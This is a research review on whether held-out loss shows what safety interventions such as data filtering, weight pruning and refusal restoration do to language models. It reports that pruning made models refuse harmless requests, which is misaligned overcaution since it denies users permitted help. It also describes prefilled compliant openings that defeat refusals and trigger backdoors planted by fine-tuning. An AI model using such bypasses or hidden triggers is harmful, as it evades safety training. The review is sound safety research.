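A run that learned very little would also leave the first two losses unchanged. The benign loss rules this out, and a run with random tokens removed again serves as a control. The loss on the opening tokens of harmful responses also needs its own average, because if a filter masks only those tokens, the mean loss over the whole response can fall even though the model is no more likely to start a harmful answer.

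There is little direct evidence for this pattern in fine-tuning. The main results for TOSS measure behaviour and are consistent with the table, but a model can give better replies even if its loss on a fixed set of harmful answers has changed.

Pretraining is different because the model starts from random weights and has no refusals to preserve. The useful comparison is with a model trained on the unfiltered data. The filtered model should end up with higher loss than that model on the unwanted subject and about the same loss on everything else.

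### Removing a subject from pretraining

*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) measured both losses. The researchers removed medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous capabilities, which the models they could train were too small to show. A classifier marked each token of a large web dataset as medical or not. One version of the filter only masked the loss on medical tokens. The other, called removal, also replaced each medical token with a placeholder, so the model never saw it. For comparison, the researchers discarded whole documents that a second classifier judged to be medical.

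They then computed the loss on medical papers, biology papers, and papers from unrelated fields. Biology was the hardest subject to protect because it overlaps so much with medicine. They also removed unrelated tokens from each test set, because the ordinary words in a medical paper would have diluted any change in the loss on the medical words.

The experiments used models of 521 million parameters and filters that removed between 3% and 50% of all tokens, depending on their strictness. At any given loss on medical text, token filtering gave a lower loss on biology text than document filtering did. When a biology article contains a few medical sentences, a document filter must either discard the whole article or keep those sentences.

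The effect grew with model size. Rathi and Radford express it as a compute slowdown, the ratio of the compute used to train the filtered model to the compute an unfiltered model would need to reach the same medical loss. For their largest models, with 1.8 billion parameters, the slowdown was over 7,000-fold for token removal and around 30-fold for document filtering.

These ratios are much larger than the differences in loss behind them, because loss falls very slowly as compute grows. Suppose loss were proportional to compute raised to the power −0.05 (an invented but plausible exponent). A 30-fold slowdown would mean a loss 19% higher, and a 7,000-fold slowdown a loss 56% higher. The larger ratio also seems to depend on extrapolation. If compute grows with the square of the number of parameters, as it does when the training data grows in step with the model, an unfiltered model with 1/7,000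 of the compute would have about 22 million parameters, but the smallest model in the study had 61 million. The 30-fold slowdown for document filtering corresponds to about 330 million parameters, well within the study's range.

### Why masking makes the loss look especially high

Rathi and Radford warn that loss is a somewhat "privileged" measure for masking, since masking acts directly on the loss of the masked tokens. If a filter masks every appearance of a drug's name, the name is never the target, so the gradient never raises its probability and slightly lowers it at every other token in the dataset. The model's loss on the name can end up higher than that of a uniform guess, which is 10.8 nats for a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens. Some of the added loss therefore reflects a learned tendency to avoid certain words, on top of any ignorance of the subject.

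This effect is smaller with document filtering, because medical words still appear as targets in the documents that pass the filter. Comparing the two methods by loss alone therefore probably makes token filtering look better than it is.

Token filtering still did better on tests of behaviour. On two sets of medical exam questions, the filtered 1.8B models scored around chance. This is useful evidence because the models only had to choose among given answers, not produce a drug's name. On further medical questions, the token-filtered models did worse than the document-filtered one, while all of them did about equally well on unrelated subjects. Token filtering slightly reduced biology scores.

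Token filtering cut the correctness of free-form answers to common health questions at least tenfold, according to an automated judge. One model said that bone cysts were a type of bacteria and then kept repeating the word "bacteria". Document filtering harmed medical answers less. None of the filters caused a major loss of quality in replies to ordinary instructions.

Rathi and Radford also measured how quickly the medical loss fell again when they fine-tuned the models on medical papers. They compared the filtered models with a model treated with RMU, an unlearning method that scrambles a trained model's internal representations of chosen text. For the 1.8B models, the table shows how much fine-tuning text was needed to match the unfiltered model's loss, relative to the amount needed after RMU.

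| Method | Fine-tuning tokens needed (RMU = 1) |
|---|---|
| RMU | 1 |
| Document filtering | 1.5 |
| Token masking | 3 |
| Token removal | 13 |

The RMU model started with a substantially higher medical loss than the filtered models, but its loss dropped steeply almost at once. As with the defences against harmful fine-tuning, the starting loss poorly predicted how long the protection would last. Masking and removal also gave different results, possibly because the masked model had medical text in its context throughout pretraining and could learn something about the subject while predicting the ordinary words around it.

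Filtering depends on a good classifier. When Rathi and Radford flipped some of its labels at random, even a small increase in the error rate made the filter much less effective. A stricter threshold can compensate for a poor classifier, but it also removes more useful text and raises the loss on other subjects.

### Can a model refuse what it never learned?

A filtered model might be harder to train to refuse, since it has seen little of what it should refuse. Developers have filtered toxic text out of pretraining data for years, and Rathi and Radford cite a 2021 paper by Welbl and colleagues, among many others, on this practice. They also cite two studies that give some reason to worry, in which models that had seen less toxic text were harder to train to respond properly to it.

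The results were different for medicine. Rathi and Radford fine-tuned their 1.8B chat models to refuse health questions and answer ordinary ones. On new health questions, the model trained with token removal refused about twice as often as the unfiltered model, but it did not refuse ordinary requests notably more often. The masked model refused health questions slightly less often than the unfiltered one. The document-filtered model refused ordinary requests nearly as often as health questions.

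They suggest that the model trained with token removal only has to separate familiar words from unfamiliar ones. This wouldn't work for toxicity, because an insult can consist entirely of words that also appear in harmless training sentences. It also wouldn't support fine distinctions. Classifiers built on the filtered models' internal activations distinguished medical from non-medical tokens about as well as those built on the unfiltered model, but did poorly at distinguishing neurology from infectious disease. A developer would therefore have trouble getting the model to discuss one and refuse the other.

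These results come from counting refusals. Measuring the loss on held-out refusals would also show how much the model's probabilities changed. The refusal rate could double after either a small or a large change in the probability of the response's first word, and a large change would presumably be harder to undo.

### Filtering for dangerous biology

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained larger models, with 6.9 billion parameters rather than 1.8 billion. Instead of medicine, which is only a stand-in, they filtered out biology closer to the actual concern, such as how viruses become more transmissible. Their stronger filter discarded every document containing at least two terms from a blocklist, which removed 8.42% of the documents in the main stage of pretraining and 9.36% in a shorter final stage. A weaker version sent flagged documents in the final stage to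 a classifier, which restored about half of them. The filtered models repeated a little of their data so that they trained on as many tokens as the unfiltered one, so less training can't explain a difference between them.

This evidence concerns behaviour rather than loss, because the main measure is accuracy on WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of knowledge related to biological threats. The filtered models scored much lower on this test, with no observed decline in unrelated abilities. They also withstood up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of threat-related text, more than ten times as much as the best defences applied after training withstood.

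Accuracy is a coarse measure of how much a filter removed. O'Brien and colleagues trained their unfiltered model only until it reached 50% on the test, and blind guessing among four options gives 25%, so the filter could lower accuracy by at most 25 points. A model at chance could be close to learning the subject or very far from it and have the same accuracy. Loss on held-out text has no such floor, although it has the problem with suppressed words described above.

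The filtered models could still use dangerous information when it appeared in the prompt, for instance from a search tool. Held-out harmful responses should therefore include some whose prompts supply the relevant facts, because a filtered model might have a high loss on a technical answer when the prompt lacks those facts and a low loss when it includes them.

### Setting unsafe weights to zero

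Weight pruning sets chosen parameters of a trained model to zero without further training, so any change in loss on a fixed response comes entirely from the deletion. This change is easier to interpret than the change measured after data pruning, where two separate training runs can differ for many reasons.

Si, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Pruning Unsafe Tickets*, argue that aligned models still contain small subnetworks, inherited from pretraining, that produce unsafe replies. To find them, they collected a model's own safe and unsafe replies, cut to 50 tokens, and chose 32 representative examples of each. They then scored each weight by how much more it mattered during the unsafe replies:

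$$I = \frac{|W|\,a_{\text{unsafe}}}{|W|\,a_{\text{safe}} + \epsilon}$$

Here $|W|$ is the size of the weight, $a$ measures how strongly its input is active over the response tokens, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The size of the weight appears in both the numerator and the denominator and almost cancels, so the score mostly measures how much more active the weight's input is when the model writes something unsafe. Computing the score requires no gradients, so the method runs on modest hardware.

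The scores for individual weights are then combined into a score for each component, meaning one weight matrix in one layer. The simplest version of the search repeatedly takes the highest-scoring component and prunes 10% of its weights, until at least 3% of the model's parameters are gone. A slower version, beam search, follows five partly pruned models at once and uses loss to choose among them. As printed, the quantity it maximises is

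$$L = \text{loss on safe replies} - \text{loss on unsafe replies}.$$

This contradicts the stated aim of keeping the loss low on safe replies and raising it on unsafe ones. Suppose one candidate has a safe loss of 1 and an unsafe loss of 3, and another has a safe loss of 3 and an unsafe loss of 1. The first fits the aim better, but it scores −2 and the second scores 2, so the printed rule keeps the second. The paper most likely has a sign error, since a search that followed this rule would be expected to make the model less safe, and in the results the model became safer.

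Si and colleagues compared per-token losses before and after pruning. The losses barely changed on unsafe prompts and fell on refusals. On unsafe responses, the loss rose substantially on the first token and on some dangerous words later, such as "nitroglycerin". These are the changes one would hope for, and the rise on later words suggests that pruning affected more than the opening of the response.

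However, the evidence is weak, because the paper gives no sample size or average for the curves, which appear to be illustrative examples. The prompt losses show that the model still predicts a user's words about as well as before, which is weak support for Si and colleagues' conclusion that the model's understanding is intact. The loss on benign responses would be a better check for unintended damage, but it is the one held-out loss missing from the comparison.

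### What pruning did to the replies

The behavioural results, shown in the table for Mistral-7B, are much more thorough. Over-refusal is the share of harmless but suspicious-sounding requests that the model refused, and utility is an automated judge's rating, out of 10, of ordinary answers. The last row shows a competing method that adds a long prompt telling the model to put safety first.

| Version | Unsafe replies (%) | Over-refusal (%) | Utility |
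|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 22.8 | 22.7 | 8.07 |
| 3% pruned uniformly in one pass | 11.2 | 36.3 | 2.70 |
| Simple search | 1.67 | 46.0 | 6.96 |
| Beam search | 1.17 | 46.0 | 7.13 |
| Safety prompt | 0.00 | 59.7 | 7.33 |

Beam search nearly eliminated unsafe replies, but it doubled over-refusal and lowered utility by almost a point. The paper calls this a balanced trade-off, but that description is too favorable because the pruned model refused nearly half of the harmless requests. The safety prompt led to no unsafe replies and slightly better ordinary answers, but also to even more refusals and slower responses.

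The lower loss on refusals probably explains both columns of percentages. If pruning makes "I cannot" more probable after anything that looks dangerous, the model will refuse more requests of every kind. Its refusal rate on the harmful test requests rose from 55.7% to 93.2%.

The way Si and colleagues count unsafe replies may exaggerate the improvement. They count a reply as unsafe only if a classifier flags it and it contains none of a list of refusal phrases, which includes "I'm sorry" and the single word "illegal". A reply that apologised, or mentioned that something was illegal, and then gave the instructions anyway would count as safe. Pruning makes these phrases more likely, so it could lower the unsafe rate a little without removing any harmful content. Checking a sample of the replies that were counted as safe because of these phrases would show how much this matters.

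Pruning does not always increase over-refusal, though. On a version of Llama-3-8B whose safety training had broken down, it cut unsafe replies from 20.2% to 3.67% and over-refusal from 43.0% to 24.3%. But on Gemma-7B, over-refusal rose from 42.5% to 65.0%.

### Weights that different kinds of harm share

Si and colleagues use loss only to choose among pruned models. Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, use it to choose the weights themselves. For each weight $W$, they compute

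$$I(W) = W \cdot \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial W}$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss on a harmful response. Setting the weight to zero changes it by $-W$, so to a first approximation the loss changes by $-I(W)$. A weight of 0.5 with a gradient of −0.2 has a score of −0.1, which predicts that deleting it will raise the loss on the harmful response by 0.1 nats. The most negative scores therefore mark the weights that do most to make harmful responses probable.

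Many of those weights also matter for ordinary answers. Orgad and colleagues therefore compute the same score on harmless instructions, take its absolute value, and keep any weight that ranks high. This second score serves the same purpose as the utility model in TOSS. The harmful responses came from a copy of the same model with its refusals disabled, so differences in authorship can't explain the scores. The scores worked substantially better on plain text than with the chat template included, perhaps because the template's markers raised the scores of weights that handle formatting.

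They pruned only about 0.0005% to 0.001% of each model's parameters (40,000 to 80,000 weights in an 8B model), while Si and colleagues removed a share at least 3,000 times larger. Even so, harmfulness dropped sharply on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and two Qwen2.5 models, including when the researchers started the reply with harmful text or disabled refusals first. The models kept most of their general abilities, and instruction following declined the most. Deleting random weights of similar size from the same parts of the model did almost nothing, so the effect depends on which weights are removed.

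Pruning weights selected using one kind of harm also affected other kinds. For instance, pruning on malware examples substantially reduced the model's ability to write hate speech or give instructions for physical violence. Before testing whether pruning on malware carried over to privacy violations, Orgad and colleagues removed overlapping requests, such as those for malware that steals personal data. The weights selected for different harms overlapped considerably with one another but hardly at all with those selected for trivia questions.

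Orgad and colleagues use loss to choose which weights to prune, but they measure the outcome with a classifier that rates replies from 0 (harmless) to 1 (specific, useful help with the harmful request). Measuring the loss on held-out harmful responses would also be useful. The score used to choose each weight estimates the effect of deleting that weight alone, and deleting 40,000 at once could raise the loss by much more or much less than the sum of the estimates. Per-token loss would also show where in the response the change occurs. When they disabled refusals as well, the pruned models often produced gibberish, such as the letter "I" repeated endlessly, which suggests that pruning affected much more than the opening of the response.

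How far the effect of pruning extends seems to depend on the model's earlier training. On successive checkpoints of OLMo-3-7B, with refusals disabled and harmful text already in the reply, pruning reduced harmfulness by 38.5% after supervised fine-tuning and by 94.1% after DPO, with a similar limit on lost trivia accuracy. This fits Kumar and colleagues' finding that DPO raises the loss on unsafe text well beyond the first few tokens. But the checkpoints also differ in their training data, so the result doesn't prove that DPO is responsible.

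Pruning also made the models respond more cautiously to harmless questions about money. Llama's refusal rate on these rose from 2.3% to 70.1%. The 14B Qwen model opened 73.0% of its replies with an apology but refused only 1.4% of the time. On such a model, the loss on an apologetic opening would fall a great deal while the refusal rate hardly changed.

### Harmless fine-tuning after pruning

If harmful responses depend on a few weights, removing those weights might also protect a model from the damage harmless fine-tuning can do. Orgad and colleagues fine-tuned the original and pruned models on Dolly, the general instruction dataset, and scored their replies to harmful requests from HEx-PHI. The table also gives each model's score before fine-tuning, taken from the untranslated requests in a separate test of foreign-language prompts.

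| Model | Original, before | Original, after | Pruned, before | Pruned, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.026 | 0.300 | 0.004 | 0.036 |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 0.088 | 0.204 | 0.011 | 0.083 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 0.095 | 0.224 | 0.013 | 0.153 |

After fine-tuning, all three pruned models were less harmful than the originals, by 88%, 59% and 32%. According to the paper, fine-tuning raised harmfulness much less in the pruned models. That is true of Llama and, to a lesser extent, the 14B model. But the pruned 32B model's score rose by 0.140, slightly more than the original's 0.129, so it finished lower only because it started lower.

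Deliberately harmful fine-tuning did more damage. Training on 30 harmful examples largely restored the pruned models' ability to give harmful answers, though some of those answers had the right format but little usable content. Fine-tuning on Dolly did only partial damage. Recording the loss on held-out refusals and harmful responses at each checkpoint of the Dolly run would show whether pruning slowed the change or only made the model start further from giving harmful answers.

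## What a loss gap says about learned behaviour

Refusal training, data filtering and weight pruning can all raise the loss on a harmful response, and so can odd phrasing or a telephone number. A loss gap alone therefore doesn't show what a model has learned. Researchers can separate most of the causes by measuring the loss on the same text under several conditions, but the result still covers only the responses they chose to score, and a model can write many others.

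### Four explanations for a high loss

A response may have high loss because the model usually starts with a refusal instead, even though it could write the response. The model may also lack the knowledge, for instance because a developer filtered the subject out of the pretraining data. The wording may be unfamiliar, perhaps because a different model wrote the response. Or the text may be hard for any model to predict, as random digits are. The table shows how the loss should behave if only one of these explanations applies.

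| Test | Prefers to refuse | Lacks the knowledge | Unfamiliar wording | Inherently hard to predict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position | High at the opening | High where the facts appear | High wherever the phrasing is odd | High at arbitrary details |
| After a compliant phrase | Opening loss drops | Little change at the facts | Little change | No change |
| Paraphrase | Stays high | Stays high | Drops | Stays high if the details stay |
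| Matched benign text | Low | Low if it needs no missing facts | High in the same style | High with similar details |
| Base model | Lower at the opening | High, unless later training removed the knowledge | Often high | Equally high |
| Brief retraining on other harmful responses | Drops quickly | Drops slowly at the facts | Drops only if the new examples share the style | Hardly drops |

The compliant phrase, something like "Sure, here is the answer:", is placed before the response. It mainly affects the loss on the response's first words, because later tokens are already conditioned on the response's opening.

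The "prefers to refuse" column is based on the assumption that safety training is shallow. Kumar and colleagues found that preference training can also raise the loss on later tokens, so much of the loss might remain after a compliant phrase. Comparing right and wrong answers can then help, because a model that had learned the answers but tended to refuse should still assign higher probability to the right ones once the context commits it to answering. In one version of their biology test, O'Brien and colleagues scored each answer option separately by its length-corrected perplexity, and their filtered models did no better than chance.

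### An invented case

Suppose a library trains its chatbot to refuse requests for the endings of detective novels. A tester scores a reply that reveals an ending: "The thief was Edda Voss, who did purloin it by moonlight. Ref. 4417." The library's software picks the reference number at random. The table lists invented mean losses in nats and omits punctuation and "Ref."

| Part of the reply | Chatbot | After "Sure, here is the ending:" | Reworded in plain English | Base model | After retraining on other endings |
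|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The thief was" (3 tokens) | 4.0 | 0.9 | 3.9 | 1.1 | 0.7 |
| The thief's name (2 tokens) | 5.2 | 5.1 | 5.2 | 5.2 | 4.9 |
| "who did purloin it by moonlight" (7 tokens) | 3.6 | 3.5 | 1.4 | 3.4 | 3.3 |
| "4417" (4 tokens) | 2.3 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 2.3 |

The opening's high loss is consistent with a preference to refuse, since it appears only under the chatbot and drops after the compliant phrase. The old-fashioned clause had a high loss because of its wording, as it becomes much easier to predict in plain English. A matched benign reply describing the novel's setting in the same style would have a similarly high loss on such a clause, but not on its opening.

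The name and the reference number are harder to tell apart because neither loss changes much. To distinguish them, the tester could put the novel's last chapter in the prompt. If the loss on the name then falls to 0.3 while the loss on the number stays at 2.3, the earlier loss on the name came from a missing fact, and the loss on the number comes from its randomness.

The scored tokens have a summed loss of 56.8 nats, of which only 8.7 nats (15%) come from the difference between the chatbot and the base model on the opening. The chatbot's loss of 3.55 on spoilers therefore mostly reflects the tester's prose style, an obscure novel and a random number.

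### Retraining as a test of what remains

Brief retraining can show whether a model has lost an ability or just stopped using it. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained small models on an artificial grammar, then fine-tuned them on text that used only half of its rules. The models soon stopped writing with the omitted rules, and their loss on text that used those rules rose. But when the omitted rules appeared only in the context, the models could still use them to predict text that followed the remaining rules. They lost this ability only after orders of magnitude more fine-tuning.

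An artificial grammar also lets a researcher calculate the lowest loss that any predictor could achieve. Luo and colleagues could therefore tell when a model was close to that minimum. Nobody can calculate the minimum for ordinary prose, so the "inherently hard to predict" explanation usually has to be supported by comparisons with other models.

They found a similar pattern in a model trained on English and French and then fine-tuned only on English. It stopped writing French in well under 100 steps. When they reintroduced French early enough, the model recovered it at once, but after long fine-tuning it relearned it much less easily. So a preference against some kind of text can become a real loss of ability.

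The number of retraining steps means little without a baseline. *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026) describes edits that suppressed a secret in a model's output. Training on the secret brought it back in one to three steps, which the paper presents as evidence that the edits had not removed it. The unedited model needed two steps to reach the same probability. A model that had never seen the secret would be a better comparison, because any model can memorise a short string quickly. *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning* (2026) cites an experiment with this kind of comparison. A model that once had an ability relearned it faster than a model that had never had it learned it, although the two behaved alike before the training.

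Retraining on unrelated text avoids some of this problem because it can't teach the missing facts. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models did as badly on the biology test after fine-tuning on encyclopaedia text as they had before. The same fine-tuning quickly undid circuit breaking, which scrambles a trained model's internal activations on harmful text, so the circuit-broken models must still have contained the knowledge.

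Slow relearning doesn't prove that a model simply lacked the knowledge. *DETER* (2026) reports that medical knowledge was substantially harder to regain when researchers both filtered documents and actively suppressed the knowledge during pretraining than when they only filtered. Whether knowledge counts as concealed or erased also depends on the test. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) counts it as concealed if a prompt, password or trigger can recover it without changing the weights, and as erased otherwise. Under this definition, the unlearning method RMU erases knowledge, even though light fine-tuning can restore some of it.

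### Why one improbable response sets no limit on risk

Let $H$ be the set of all complete harmful responses to a request $x$, and let $y$ be one of them, with a summed loss of $S(y)$. The model gives one complete response at a time, so the probabilities add up:

$$P(H \mid x) = \sum_{y' \in H} P(y' \mid x) \;\ge\; P(y \mid x) = e^{-S(y)}$$

The inequality holds because the probability of $y$ is one of the terms in the sum and no term is negative. If one harmful response has a summed loss of 3 nats, the model will respond harmfully to that request at least about 5% of the time, assuming the software samples from the model's unadjusted probabilities. The loss must be summed over tokens rather than averaged, since a 100-token response with a mean loss of 0.5 nats has a probability of about $2 \times 10^{-22}$.

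A high summed loss on a harmful response does not set an upper limit on the probability that the model answers harmfully. For example, a model that always complies with harmful requests might choose between two equally likely words at 60 places in its answer. Each version of the answer would then have a summed loss of 41.6 nats, or a probability of about one in $10^{18}$, even though the probability of a harmful answer is 1.

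An upper limit on the probability of a harmful response has to come from the loss on safe responses. If one complete refusal has a summed loss of 0.05 nats, the model gives it 95.1% of the time, so at most 4.9% of its responses can be harmful. The refusal must include the token that ends the reply, because "I can't help with that" might otherwise continue with "but here is how". A researcher using this method would need safe responses whose probabilities add up to more than 99.9999% to show that the risk is below one in a million.

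*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) used the probability of a fixed harmful sentence as one stand-in for risk, because a model can compute it in a single pass. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that this misses equivalent answers, such as the same sentence with two ingredients in the opposite order. To test the method more realistically, they also sampled many replies and counted those that contained a key ingredient, which takes much more computation.

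Repeated sampling can reveal risks that a single reply does not show. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five aligned models 313 harmful requests. For each request, they compared 10,000 random samples with the reply made by always choosing the most probable token.

| Model | Harmful with the most probable tokens (% of requests) | At least one harmful sample in 10,000 (% of requests) |
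|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6 | 99.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6 | 74.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6 | 63.9 |
| Phi-4 | 1.0 | 27.1 |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3 | 17.9 |

An automated judge classified the replies, and with so many samples, even a low error rate could affect the results. If the judge wrongly flagged one safe reply in 10,000, these errors alone would cause it to mark about 63% of the requests. The low figure for Olmo suggests that the judge is more accurate than that. If its error rate were the same for every model and request, the rate could be at most about one in 50,000, which is too low to explain most of the Llama-3.1 result.

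Rewording a request slightly can also greatly change the probability of a harmful reply. Angell and colleagues had another model write 25 ordinary rewordings of each request. For a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the estimated probability of a harmful reply from Llama-3.1-8B was about one in 8 million with the original wording and 28% with the riskiest rewording. This contrast is larger than a typical one because it uses the worst of 25 rewordings, and an estimate as small as one in 8 million is hard to check. But sampling confirmed that the high-risk rewordings produced harmful replies sooner.

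Their estimation method makes better use of loss than scoring one fixed response does. They create an unsafe version of the model by shifting its internal activations, sample replies from it, and have a judge identify the harmful ones. Each harmful reply then gets the weight

$$\frac{p_{\text{target}}(y \mid x)}{p_{\text{unsafe}}(y \mid x)} = e^{S_{\text{unsafe}}(y) - S_{\text{target}}(y)}$$

and safe replies count as zero. The average over all samples estimates how often the original model would respond harmfully. Suppose half of the unsafe model's replies are harmful, each with a summed loss of 40 nats under the unsafe model and 47 under the original. Each has a weight of 0.0009, so the estimated risk is about one in 2,200, even though the original model gives any one of these replies a probability of only $4 \times 10^{-21}$.

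With 1,000 samples, these estimates generally agreed with the results of sampling the original model 10,000 times. The method requires access to the model's weights and still depends on the judge.

Harmful behaviour can also be an action, such as a call to a software tool. In *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals*, Jaipersaud and Creager (2026) measure how well the preference indicated by a model's answer-token probabilities carries over to what the model does when it generates freely. They also distinguish models that rarely act harmfully because they refuse from those that rarely do so because their responses often reach no decision. A high loss on the harmful action would not show which of these explanations applies.

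### A loss gap that persisted while refusals weakened

*Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning* (Bach, Nguyen-Tang and colleagues, 2025) draws a much stronger conclusion from harmful loss. The researchers fine-tuned aligned models on Dolly using LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights fixed. They compared each model's loss on individual examples before and after fine-tuning. They measured harmful response rates on 382 requests from AdvBench, another safety benchmark.

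| Model | Correlation of losses on HEx-PHI | Harmful responses before fine-tuning (%) | Harmful responses after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 0.992 | 0.0 | 21.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.994 | 0.0 | 24.7 |

On Dolly, the correlations were only 0.056 and 0.014. Bach and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning leaves the models' safety mechanisms structurally intact and only shifts them to less influential regions of the parameter space.

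The correlation can't support this, because it doesn't change when every example's loss shifts by the same amount. If three texts have mean losses of 7, 8 and 9 nats per token before fine-tuning and 5, 6 and 7 afterwards, the correlation is exactly 1. Yet with that 2-nat drop, a 20-token text becomes about $2 \times 10^{17}$ times more probable. A high correlation shows only that the texts that were hardest to predict before fine-tuning are still the hardest, as expected if some texts are stranger than others. The very low correlations on ordinary text are more surprising.

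The paper also maps the loss surface as the weights move in two chosen directions. For Llama-3 8B Instruct, the curvature of this surface differed by 1.46% on harmful text and 20.37% on general text. But this measure is also a correlation, and raising or lowering the whole surface does not change its curvature.

Average losses include the overall level. For Llama-3 8B Instruct, the average on harmful text was 8.54 in one model state and 8.09 in the other, while the averages on benign text fell from 1.82–1.95 before fine-tuning to 1.08–1.24 afterwards. The loss gap widened whichever harmful figure was from before fine-tuning. On the closely related Llama-3.1 8B, the harmful response rate rose from 1.4% to 25.5% after the same kind of fine-tuning. A large and growing loss gap evidently didn't mean that fine-tuning had left refusals intact.

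The most likely reason is that the loss doesn't cover harmful responses. The paper defines loss over an "input sequence" and describes HEx-PHI as a set of harmful instructions. Appendix C.3, which compares losses across three model families, refers only to "harmful content" and doesn't mention scoring responses. If the loss covers only the requests, it is almost no evidence of whether the model will comply. The benign examples from Dolly and Alpaca include answers, so the comparison may be between requests alone and text that includes responses.

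Some of the losses also seem too high. The appendix lists losses on harmful responses of up to 13.11 nats. Guessing uniformly among 150,000 tokens, roughly the largest vocabulary size among these models, gives a loss of 11.9, so the models would be doing worse than random guessing on readable English. One possible explanation is that the average includes padding, the filler that software adds to make short texts equally long. The amount of padding stays the same after fine-tuning, so it could also contribute to the near-perfect correlations. Publishing the loss for each token would show whether padding explains the high losses and whether it contributes to the correlations.

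### Raising the harmful loss again

Bach and colleagues then try to restore safety by increasing the harmful loss while allowing the loss on useful examples to rise by no more than 0.1 nats. They calculate the change in the weights as

$$\Delta\theta = H_{\text{retain}}^{-1}\,\nabla L_{\text{forget}}$$

where $\nabla L_{\text{forget}}$ is the direction that raises the harmful loss fastest, and $H_{\text{retain}}$ describes how sharply the loss on useful examples curves in each direction. Multiplying by its inverse shrinks movement in directions where a small step would do a lot of damage.

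Suppose the weights can move in only two directions, which raise the harmful loss equally fast. The useful loss is at its minimum and has a curvature of 10 in one direction and 0.1 in the other. Raising the harmful loss by 1 nat would add 1.26 nats to the useful loss if the weights moved equally in both directions, but only 0.05 if the formula set the size of each move. The real method approximates the curvature and takes three rounds of about seven minutes each on one GPU. The printed algorithm has an extra minus sign, presumably a mistake, that would make it lower the harmful loss.

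The harmful response rate fell to 3.0% for Llama-3.1 8B, 1.5% for Qwen and 0% for Llama-2. Qwen's accuracy on school mathematics, which had dropped from 76.4% to 60.2% during fine-tuning, recovered to 75.1%, and its loss on the Dolly test set rose only from 1.2 to 1.4. The correlation with the original model's harmful losses was almost the same in a model that answered a quarter of harmful requests (0.994) and one that answered hardly any (0.996).

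The higher harmful loss may not have caused these gains, because each update also shrinks the LoRA matrices towards zero, which moves the model back towards its original, safer weights. The recovery in mathematics and the rise in the correlation on Dolly from 0.014 to about 0.46 would both fit this explanation. Applying the shrinkage alone would show how much it contributes.

Raising the loss on particular text also doesn't determine which other responses become more probable. *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) gives an example from preference training. For more than 70% of the prompts, both the preferred and the rejected response were refusals. Training made the preferred refusals less probable too, and the refusal rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4%.

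Bach and colleagues' restored models refused more, but the protection was still shallow. When the researchers supplied the first four tokens of a non-refusing reply, attacks on the restored Llama-3.1 8B succeeded 63.0% of the time, compared with 78.4% after ordinary fine-tuning and 47.4% for the original model.

The broader idea, that a model can stop refusing without losing the ability to refuse, may still be right. Luo and colleagues' results show that a model can stop using an ability long before it loses it. Restoring refusals with only 50 harmful examples for the loss gradient is better evidence for the idea than the correlations are. A researcher could test it properly by applying the same procedure to a model that had learned to follow instructions but had never had safety training. If that model became safe just as easily, the procedure would be creating refusals rather than recovering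 them.

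## Unsafe behaviour that loss does not reveal

A model can have a high loss on every harmful response in a test set and still be unsafe. Its harmful behaviour may depend on a phrase missing from the test prompts, concern a subject nobody tested, or occur too rarely to noticeably change the average loss. Loss also becomes less informative once developers train on it directly. In most of these cases, a different loss measurement could have revealed the problem, but researchers would have needed to know roughly what to test for.

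### Hidden triggers

A backdoor is a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, such as an odd phrase. Qi and colleagues created one by fine-tuning two aligned models on 100 harmful requests paired with refusals, and 100 harmful requests containing a trigger, paired with harmful answers. The table gives the percentage of replies that were harmful. The constrained version uses their limit on changes to the opening tokens.

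| Model | Fine-tuning | Without trigger | With trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | None | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Ordinary | 7.6 | 90.9 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Constrained | 1.9 | 10.9 |
| Gemma-1.1-7B-IT | None | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Gemma-1.1-7B-IT | Ordinary | 2.0 | 82.3 |
| Gemma-1.1-7B-IT | Constrained | 1.5 | 1.9 |

Testing without the trigger reveals only a slight sign of the unsafe behaviour in Llama and none in Gemma. These results come from replies, but loss should also fail to reveal the behaviour without the trigger, because it depends on the prompt. The fine-tuning data taught both models to refuse ordinary harmful requests, so the loss on harmful answers to those requests should stay high. Even if one test prompt in 10,000 happened to contain the trigger, and this lowered the loss on that answer by 6 nats, the average would fall by only 0.0006 nats.

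The constraint works well here without knowledge of the trigger, but only someone who controls the fine-tuning can use it. A company that downloads a finished model would have to search for the trigger. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 33 trillion possible three-token triggers, and testing them all at a million per second would take about a year. The poisoned answers are openly harmful, so someone who has the training data could plausibly find them with a filter like TOSS.

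### Emergent misalignment

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned aligned models to write code with security flaws that the user had not asked for. The models then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, which the researchers called emergent misalignment. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) describes two controls that did not have this effect: training on secure code, and training on insecure code that the user had requested for a harmless educational purpose.

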